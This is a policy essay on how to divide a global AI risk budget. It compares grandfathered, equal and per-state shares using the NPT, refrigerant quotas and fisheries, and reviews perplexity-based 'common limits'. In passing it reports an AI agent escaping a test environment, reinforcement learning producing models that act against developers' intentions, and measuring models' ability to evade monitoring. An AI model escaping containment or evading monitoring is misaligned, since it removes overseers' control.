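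The treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons but not how many the five may have, which is the reverse of a per-developer AI threshold. In the four-developer example, a rule like the NPT would recognise A, B, C and D and bar everyone else from the frontier. Total risk would start at 250 units, and the rule would allow it to rise to 490 if A, B and C each doubled theirs. If the cutoff date fell just before D reached the frontier, D would have to stop. Total risk would then fall by only 10 units, and the developer that produces the most benefit per unit of risk would be lost.

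Most states without nuclear weapons nevertheless wanted the treaty. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in June 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, according to a roll call published by the IAEA. Another 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and France.

A government that promised not to build nuclear weapons got the same promise from its neighbours, with inspectors to check it, and that was worth having even if the Americans and Russians kept their weapons. Some governments also had a powerful ally. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts, describes a 1960 American intelligence estimate that West Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan would rather cooperate with the United States than build their own weapons. The commitment also had limits. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten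 its supreme interests, and it originally gave the treaty 25 years, after which the parties would decide by majority vote how long to extend it.

On 11 May 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. As part of the package, they called for a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist. By agreeing to the extension, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the expiry date, their best means of pressing the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm. They can't easily rewrite the terms either, because Article VIII lets any of the five veto an amendment. This is a strong argument for giving every share of a risk budget an end date and letting no holder veto what replaces it.

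### Fewer nuclear powers than anyone expected

In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) feared that the number of nuclear powers would rise from 4 to 10 by 1970, and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Three years later, according to Yusuf's summary, the strategist Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 by 1995.

| Forecast | For the year | Expected nuclear powers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
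| Kennedy, 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | 1995 | 32 | 8 |

The actual figures include Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and count India from its 1974 test. Beaton named 24 countries that might become nuclear powers between 1975 and 1995. Only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined it in the 1990s and sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

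Nine states have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Yusuf argues that the early forecasts were wrong partly because experts focused on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. He attributes the slow spread to several factors, including states' own intentions and their many incentives to abstain. In 1962, six years before the treaty, Beaton and John Maddox assessed ten countries that could build a bomb by about 1971 and described the mood in eight of them as non-nuclear, though two of those eight, India and Israel, went on to build one.

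The treaty probably helped the other six remain without nuclear weapons, as they already wanted, since each could see that its neighbours had made the same promise. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, judges that the United States and the international community have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That is a fair description of the result, however much the treaty contributed to it.

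### The promise to disarm

Disarmament has gone less well than the totals suggest. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of warheads fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of 83%. But the peak came sixteen years after the treaty took effect, and most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The five recognised powers own 96% of all warheads, so the four states outside the treaty explain very little of this.

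Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states are acting against the objective and spirit of the treaty. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI obliges states to complete disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The nuclear powers can answer that the article sets no date and also mentions general disarmament by all states. That defence was easier to make while they were cutting their arsenals. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026 with no successor. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other state, France has ordered an increase in its own, and Britain has raised the ceiling on the size of its arsenal.

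The parties hold a conference to review the treaty about every five years, and the last three have failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes all three failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In May 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

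Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that the conferences shouldn't focus on such issues. On that reading, the failures are poor evidence that anger over disarmament has broken the treaty. But they do show that a privileged state can block the meeting where others are supposed to hold it to account. The dispute over Iran also affects the treaty's bargain directly. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed the sites. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspections won't protect them.

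Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to vote in 2017 for a rival, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in 2021 and bans the weapons for all parties, regardless of when they first tested one. A nuclear-armed state may join if it accepts a deadline for destroying its arsenal, but none has. The prohibition treaty therefore covers none of the 12,187 warheads, though it is fairer than the NPT. An AI risk budget with equal terms would likewise leave most of the risk uncovered if state X, home to 200 of the 250 units, stayed out.

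### Was an unequal treaty still worth having?

The best defence of the NPT is that a world with few nuclear powers is safer for nearly everyone, including the states that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear powers make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while the 32 that Beaton feared would make 496. If every pair carried the same small risk, the danger would be almost fourteen times as great. The risk actually varies enormously between pairs, and is very low for Britain and France, for example, but it is clear enough that more nuclear powers would mean more danger.

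The argument supports stopping newcomers, but it doesn't show that the five deserve their position or needed 70,300 warheads. Sweden is safer because Finland has no bomb, and it would be safer still if Russia had fewer. For AI, the same reasoning would support a limit on new frontier developers only alongside an enforceable cut for existing ones. People in W, who have no share, might reasonably accept that arrangement if it reduced the total from 250 units to 100, but they would have little reason to if the total stayed at 250. Like the earlier arguments for grandfathering, this one might justify a temporary concession to get the leaders to join, but not a permanent one.

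### AI proposals that borrow from it

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which lets parties export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Chips suit this approach because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide. They also go out of date quickly, so a country can't stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

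This agreement has no cutoff date, so a state that fails the standard can meet it later and start buying chips. That is a large improvement on the NPT. The leaders would also have to regulate their own developers, keep track of their chips and prevent excessively risky training runs, the computations that produce a model. But the penalty for breaking the rules is the loss of chips, which would hurt some states more than others. The United Arab Emirates imports its advanced chips and would suffer immediately. To punish the United States, which leads the present export controls, suppliers such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan would have to act against their own ally.

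Belfield accepts that critics may see the same unfair divide as in the NPT. He also thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. He responds that the export controls in force when he wrote cut off China's access to advanced chips entirely, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has gone further and drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the limits apply to every party, including those two:

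- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
- Training runs above 10²² operations need advance approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to reach 10²² operations.

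These limits would restrict the leaders most. Some 2025 models had already used several times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. However, the draft leaves existing models in use, which favours whoever has built the best ones.

The system would privilege the United States and China by letting them run it. They would be the only initial members of its executive council, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any country. A hospital group in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized medical model might therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing. An American developer would need the same two permissions, but one would come from its own government. The council could add members only if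 its existing members agreed.

Scher and colleagues cite an older precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which resembles a divided risk budget more closely than the NPT does. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The shares roughly followed existing strength, but the leaders had to scrap ships too. Japan came to resent its smaller share and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave. Numerical shares can therefore force real cuts, but they may not last once a growing power wants more than a share based on its past strength.

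This matters for the American pacing proposals of September 2026. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to slow down without losing the American lead, which would require China to agree to stay behind. China rejected better terms under the NPT, which recognized it from the start as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. It denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and stayed out until 1992. The draft by Scher and colleagues at least offers China the same limits and veto as the United States.

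### Where the comparison fails

Governments own the world's nuclear warheads, so a treaty among governments covers everyone who has them. But private companies build most frontier AI. A state that a treaty recognised as an AI power would still have to decide how much risk each of its companies could take, and companies that disliked its decision might move staff or computing power abroad.

A country that gives up nuclear weapons also loses little in ordinary life. It can still run reactors, although the machines that enrich uranium for them can enrich it for weapons too. AI's uses are much harder to separate, because a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone make a poison. A state that stayed away from frontier AI would have to forgo some of those benefits or buy them from the leaders. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this loss by exempting activities such as self-driving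 cars and medical technology, but unequal limits would still deprive latecomers of far more than the NPT does.

AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, partly because models can be copied. A warhead needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and years to produce, whereas anyone who steals or downloads a trained model can copy the file. Scher and colleagues concede that no one can stop people from using models that developers have already released. Better training methods also weaken any limit on computing power. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that once needed 27 times as much computation. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in a similar way. Their draft restricts research as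 well as chips because of these improvements in training methods.

A nuclear test happens on a specific date, and other countries can usually detect it. AI has no equivalent event, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and they may keep what they learn secret. A treaty would have to define an AI power by some proxy, such as the largest training run a state's developers had completed. The NPT's cutoff date was eighteen months before governments signed, so no state could rush to test a bomb to qualify. An AI treaty could also use a past date, but only if governments could establish which models each developer had trained by then.

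## Would announcing a rule start a race to build up a baseline?

Suppose a regulator announces that next year's activity will decide each developer's grandfathered share. Every developer then has a reason to take more risk next year, because one year of extra risk earns a larger share for as long as the rule lasts. If A raises its risk from 120 units to 150 and the others carry on as before, the total for that year goes from 250 to 280, and the 100-unit budget divides like this:

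| Developer | Risk in baseline year | Share | Share if A had not raised its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 53.6 | 48 |
| B | 80 | 28.6 | 32 |
| C | 40 | 14.3 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 3.6 | 4 |

A gains 5.6 units a year at its rivals' expense, worth about $560 million annually at the $100 million per unit assumed earlier. Everyone else in the world bears 30 extra units of risk in the baseline year, almost a third of what the whole budget will later allow.

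Smaller developers have even more to gain. If D, rather than A, had added the 30 units, its share would have risen from 4 units to 14.3. If all four developers raised their risk by a quarter, the total would reach 312.5 units and nobody's share would change. But a developer that held back while the others raised their risk would lose part of its share. B's would drop from 32 units to 27.4.

The incentive is even stronger if the cap is a percentage of the baseline. Under a rule that everyone must cut to 40% of their baseline risk, A's extra 30 units would raise its share to 60 and the total budget to 112. A would gain 12 units instead of 5.6, and its rivals would have less reason to complain because they would lose nothing.

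### What other industries did when they saw a limit coming

Chinese refrigerant makers raced to build up a baseline from 2020 to 2022. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 international agreement, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline depends on average use in 2020–22, and the cap took effect in 2024. Chinese companies expected their own quotas to depend on their sales in those years. Huanqiu's *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, a January 2023 news report on the end of the fight for quotas, describes them selling with almost no regard for cost. R32, one of the main HFCs, sold for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make. Juhua, the largest producer, sold 46% more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32% lower. By late 2022 the industry had more than twice the capacity it was using.

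The pandemic also reduced demand, so the quotas don't explain all of the losses. But the companies were open about selling to earn quota. One had stopped making R32 in late 2022 because it thought its existing sales would earn it about enough quota. Another asked why it would go on selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. Across developing countries, HFC production and consumption began to fall in 2023, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts China's consumption that year at 85% of its cap in *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, so consumption could grow by almost 18% without exceeding the cap. Some of that room comes from an extra allowance for older refrigerants in the formula.

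An American clam fishery offers a cleaner test because it can be compared with a neighbouring one. In *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), the economist Sylvia Brandt studied surf clams and ocean quahogs off the Atlantic coast. Regulators gave both fisheries tradable quotas in 1990, but during the negotiations, from 1985 to 1989, the industry expected quotas only for surf clams, based on each boat's past catch. Owners brought idle boats back into use, and the median number of active surf clam boats rose from 119 to 138. It fell to 56 once the quotas were in place. Surf clam productivity dropped by 5.5% during the negotiations, compared with 1.2% for quahogs, but it had varied so much in earlier years that the number of boats is better evidence.

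The surf clam fishery already had a limit on its total catch, so the extra boats mostly took clams that other boats would have caught. Nothing limits total AI risk before a budget begins, so a similar race among developers would increase that risk.

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. The researcher Lambert Schneider explains in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* that HFC-23 warms the climate so powerfully that a factory gets thousands of credits for each tonne. The credits could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gas, so factories could profit by making more of it. The scheme had safeguards, which Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*,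 describes as aimed mainly at setting a realistic baseline. But a limit on credits can become a production target. EIA (2010) reported that several plants made smaller or more variable amounts of HCFC-22 before credits were available, then made exactly the amount eligible for credits each year. The rules also denied credit for some real reductions, which may have offset much of the harm.

Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found the same incentive in Russia under a sister scheme. Waste gases at two chemical plants rose steeply after crediting began in 2008. Output of the main product did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so ordinary growth can't explain the increase. The plants earned credits for as long as they kept destroying gas, whereas a clam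 boat's catch stopped counting once the quotas were fixed.

Some American landowners have felled trees early to avoid a rule altogether. The Endangered Species Act forbids damage to a protected species' habitat only where the species is present. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, followed 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being felled if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Landowners near many colonies also felled their trees two and a half to three years younger on average, probably because a few cut decades early while most changed nothing.

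That effect is modest over six years, but people can move much faster when they see a deadline. Lueck and Michael also mention that when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. According to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), when federal officials began mapping woodpecker habitat around one town in 2006, owners applied to clear their land as soon as they heard.

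The response also depends on how much people stand to lose. During the 1990s the government halved the amount of forest required for each colony and offered landowners protection from further restrictions if they looked after the birds they already had. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper (Lueck and Michael, 2004), found little sign of early felling in that decade.

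### What could an AI developer inflate?

If the baseline is computing power, a developer can rent more chips and start training runs it would otherwise have skipped. If it is the number of models released, the developer can split one model into three or release the next one early. If it is the number of users, the developer can give the service away. All of this costs money, as it did for the clam boats and the refrigerant makers. A baseline measured in risk is especially dangerous because a developer may be able to raise its risk and save money at the same time, by postponing expensive testing and safeguards.

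A developer could also inflate its reported risk without raising its real risk. Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to tempt companies to underestimate risk, but a baseline year would tempt them to overestimate it. A simple defence is for the regulator to use the same method to set the baseline and to check compliance afterwards. Suppose A's true risk is 120 units and it reports 150. It gets a share of 53.6 units, but if the regulator keeps overstating A's risk by a quarter, A can run only 42.9 units of true risk, less than the 48 it would have been allowed had it reported honestly.

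Real inflation is harder to detect. Schneider and Kollmuss could compare waste gas with the main product, and a regulator could similarly check whether a developer's computing power had doubled without any change in its models or sales. This might catch pure waste, but it would miss a company like Juhua, which sold real refrigerant to customers, and it might wrongly accuse a developer whose research had simply failed. Brandt used quahogs as a comparison group, and Lueck and Michael used forests far from any woodpeckers. A regulator with four frontier developers, all expecting the same rule, would have no unaffected group to compare them with.

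Frontier developers are also growing quickly, which makes baseline inflation hard to spot. But it may also leave less room for it, since a company already using every chip it can get has no idle chips to put to work. And a developer that visibly became more reckless while legislators were writing the law might provoke a stricter one. These restraints could make the race smaller than the one in refrigerants, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on them when it can remove the reward for inflating a baseline.

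### Removing the reward

The most direct remedy is to use a baseline period that ended before anyone expected the rule. When the United States began rationing HFCs in 2022, its Environmental Protection Agency based each company's allowances on its three highest years of production or imports between 2011 and 2019, which companies could no longer change. India's baseline under the Kigali Amendment, by contrast, uses the average of 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to PARIVESH, the government's environmental clearance portal, so its producers have known the baseline years in advance, as China's did.

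For AI, 2027 would be a bad baseline year, and 2026 is doubtful now that leading developers have publicly discussed limits on the pace of progress. Using 2025 would be safer, but nobody measured catastrophic risk that year, so developers would have to reconstruct it and would argue over the result. A 2025 baseline would also leave out developers that started later, such as D if it had begun only in 2026.

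Even a past baseline works only if it is early enough. Brandt thought that owners in two other American fisheries had probably begun adding boats and equipment without waiting for an announcement, merely because a ban on new quota schemes had expired.

A regulator that isn't ready to choose a baseline can still set a cut-off date, after which no activity will count toward it. Brandt recommends setting the date before negotiations begin. An early cut-off in the surf clam fishery would have removed the reason to bring back idle boats during the talks, even though the formula wasn't settled until 1989. This is harder among states, because no government can impose a date on the others, and those growing fastest will want a later one.

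A cut-off date also doesn't deter people like the North Carolina landowners, who wanted to finish before the rule applied. A developer might likewise rush to release a model that the law would soon forbid, and if people can download the model, the developer can't recall it. Preventing such a rush requires a temporary limit on training and release while the rule is being written.

Averaging the baseline over several years reduces the reward for a brief burst of activity. If A adds 30 units in one year of a three-year baseline, its average rises only to 130 and its share to 50, a gain of 2 units instead of 5.6. But A can still gain the full 5.6 by adding 30 units in all three years, which exposes the world to 90 extra units of risk. Averaging can smooth out an unusual year in the past, but it can prolong the race if the baseline includes future years. The Chinese refrigerant makers faced a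 three-year average and sold at a loss for three years.

Regulators could base shares on something other than risk, as the American sulphur dioxide programme did with fuel, but developers would then have a reason to inflate that measure. Some measures are harder to inflate profitably than others. Juhua's sales volume rose 46% while its price fell 32%, leaving its HFC revenue almost unchanged, so a revenue baseline would not have rewarded its price war with a larger share. But two companies can inflate their revenue by buying from each other, and a profitable product may be safe or dangerous. Computing power is more closely related to risk, but developers might inflate it by training more powerful models.

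Auctions remove the baseline. A would have to pay for every unit, and taking extra risk in the year before the sale would not get it any free units. But rich incumbents could outbid everyone else, or buy units just to keep them from rivals. Companies that expect free shares will also oppose an auction. Brandt notes that economists prefer auctions for fishing quotas, but that auctions had not been politically viable.

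### Baselines that keep updating

This all assumes the regulator sets the baseline once. If it recalculates shares each year from the previous year's use, every year is a baseline year and the incentive never goes away. Suppose A has 48 units and finds a safer method that lets it do the same work with 30. Under a fixed baseline, it keeps all 48 and can use or sell the other 18. If the baseline is updated and the other developers use their full shares, A's next share is 30/82 of the budget, or 36.6 units. A loses 11.4 units by becoming safer, so it would do better to find another risky use for the 18 it saved.

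An enforced cap would stop this race from pushing the total above 100 units. But the total would rarely fall below 100, because anyone who left a unit unused would risk a smaller share later. Updating the baseline would also do little for latecomers, although helping them is one of the reasons to update it. D, which is allowed 4 units, can't build up a record of using more than 4 unless it buys units from its competitors.

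Regulators will still need to revise shares, since a baseline from 2025 would make little sense in 2035. They can do this when shares expire, as long as they commit in advance not to base the next division on how much risk each developer took in the meantime.

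## Should every developer or every state get the same share?

Equal shares need no baseline, so developers can't increase theirs by taking extra risk before the rule begins. A latecomer also gets as much as the leader once it qualifies. But "the same for everyone" can mean three different rules. A regulator could divide the budget equally among developers, divide it equally among states, or set the same limit for each developer however many there are. A uniform limit doesn't divide anything, so the total grows with the number of developers:

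| Developers | Equal share of 100 units | Most they can cause together | Uniform limit | Most they can cause together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 250 |

### Equal shares for developers

In the four-developer example, each developer gets 25 units, but D needs only 10. If the regulator lets the other 15 lapse, the developers use 85 in total. If it instead divides them equally among A, B and C, those three get 30 each and D keeps 10. A then has to cut its risk by 75%, B by 62.5% and C by 25%, while D doesn't have to cut at all.

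Equal division produces 380 points of benefit, compared with 336 under grandfathering, but only because A happens to take the most risk and produce the least benefit per unit. Equal division ignores benefit. If A and D swapped benefit figures, equal shares would do worse than grandfathering.

The fairness argument is also weaker than it sounds. People have a claim to equal treatment because each of them has a life to lose, and that reason doesn't apply to a company, which is a legal form. B and C would each get 30 units, though B serves 40% of the world's use and C serves 10%, and it is hard to see why B's users should have to share the same amount as C's. The 6 billion people of W would get nothing because they have no developer.

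Equal shares give a newcomer a generous allocation once it is admitted, so the other developers have a reason to keep it out. If a fifth developer arrived and wanted at least 30 units, A, B and C would each drop from 30 to 22.5, which would cost each of them $750 million a year at the $100 million per unit assumed earlier. They would lobby for a demanding definition of "frontier developer". The regulator would need some definition, because otherwise a thousand start-ups could register and get a tenth of a unit each. Whether a latecomer got a share would then depend mostly on whether it met that definition.

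### When one company becomes two

The worst flaw in dividing the budget by the number of companies is that a company can increase its share by splitting. Suppose A splits into two equal companies, each wanting 60 units. Of the five developers, D still gets 10 units and the other four get 22.5 each, so A's two halves get 45 units where A alone got 30. B and C lose 7.5 units each, although nobody's technology has changed. If A split into ten, its parts would get about 77 units in total, and D would get less than the 10 it needs.

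B would then have to split too. If A and B each split in two, they would get 36 units apiece, while C, which didn't split, would get 18. Equal shares also penalise mergers. If A and B merged, their combined share would drop from 60 units to 50, even if they had merged to stop racing each other. D would take 10 units and C the 40 it can use. Grandfathering doesn't have this problem, because each half of A would inherit half of A's baseline. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, only proportional rules prevent claimants from gaining by splitting.

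For example, the 2018 US farm law limited the main crop subsidies to $125,000 a year per person, but a general partnership can have a separate limit for each partner who takes an active part in the farming. A farm with ten such partners could therefore receive up to $1.25 million a year.

The usual remedy is to treat all companies under common control as one. Regulators can enforce this if they check who controls each company in practice. In an American auction of radio spectrum that ended in January 2015, two small companies claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The Federal Communications Commission refused the discounts because Dish Network, a large satellite television company, owned 85% of each company and, in the commission's judgment, controlled both.

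Control is harder to define among AI developers, because they invest in one another. Court documents in 2025 showed that Google, which has its own frontier developer, owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights. A test based on votes would count Google and Anthropic as two developers, while a test based on any shared investor would count them as one and might lump much of the industry together. A developer could also get around an ownership test by licensing its model to a company that it doesn't own. So the regulator should also count two companies as one if they build on the same unreleased model.

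A successor rule would be simpler. The regulator would record which developers existed on a past date, and any companies that A later split into would have to share its 30 units. But the regulator would need to tell a piece of A from a real newcomer, which can be difficult. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a rival, and the two are now clearly separate developers. A reasonable test is whether the new company started with A's models, chips or money. If so, it should share A's units, but if it took only people, it should count as new. Even then, equal shares would give every group of senior researchers a reason to leave, since their new company could claim a full share.

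### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

The most prominent recent proposal for equal treatment is a uniform limit on capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then reverse the sign. The average over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.70 means 50%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's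 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

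A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the political case in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

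They do say that equality is meant to stop cautious companies from being left behind. In September, when an AI agent got out of a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. It says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Under a common limit, a company at the limit could stop without its rivals passing it.

Such a limit would hold back the leader first and leave followers free to catch up, so it does well on the entrenchment test. But like any uniform limit, it lets the total grow as followers catch up. To keep the total at 100 units, the regulator would have to tighten the limit each time another developer reached it, and developers already at the limit would have to withdraw models.

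The same numerical limit may not be equally strict for two companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%. If one reads the word as a single token, its log perplexity is 1.39. If the other reads it as two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its log perplexity is 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but an unadjusted limit would stop the one with shorter tokens first. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The calculation is easy, since one can measure log perplexity per character. But the result also depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on which text to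 use and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

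| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes Kaplan's other two objections, which both concern incentives. First, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that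 flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic has an interest in adjusting the limit, since an unadjusted one would stop it before OpenAI. But Kaplan's best evidence is OpenAI's own loss figures, and others reached similar conclusions independently. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

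In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress, using a model fitted to 19 downloadable reasoning systems released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among systems with the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best downloadable reasoning systems. So a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% range from about a third to three-quarters of the present speed. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into later training. Halving the speed would allow more time for safety work, but it wouldn't limit how capable or risky systems could eventually become.

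Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside "other measurements", so much of the disagreement is about those. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they still describe one developer at a time.

### Equal shares for states

Dividing the budget equally among states does fix the total. With W treated as a single state, each of the four gets 25 units:

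| State | People | Share | Units used | Share per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 million | 25 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Y | 1.4 billion | 25 | 25 | 1.8 |
| Z | 200 million | 25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| W | 6 billion | 25 | 0 | 0.4 |

The developers use only 60 units, because D needs no more than 10 and W has no developer. The unused units aren't necessarily wasted, since the budget is a maximum and W's people are safer if W leaves its 25 units unused. W could also sell them to X for $2.5 billion a year, or about 42 cents per person in W. Grandfathering and equal shares for developers would not give W this choice.

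The argument for giving every state the same share is that states are legally equal. Each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whatever its size. But a risk budget affects people, and equal state shares give Z thirty times as much per person as W. The gap is even wider among real states. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would get the same share as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Anyone who thinks that people should count equally will therefore reject the rule.

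Using a single state W also understates how severe the rule would be. If the UN's 193 members split the budget equally, each would get about half a unit. X, Y and Z would have about 1.6 units between them and would have to buy the rest from 190 other governments. Companies could also set up subsidiaries wherever there were units to use, much as shipowners already register ships in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, often without having much other business there. A could then collect many national shares without splitting up at home.

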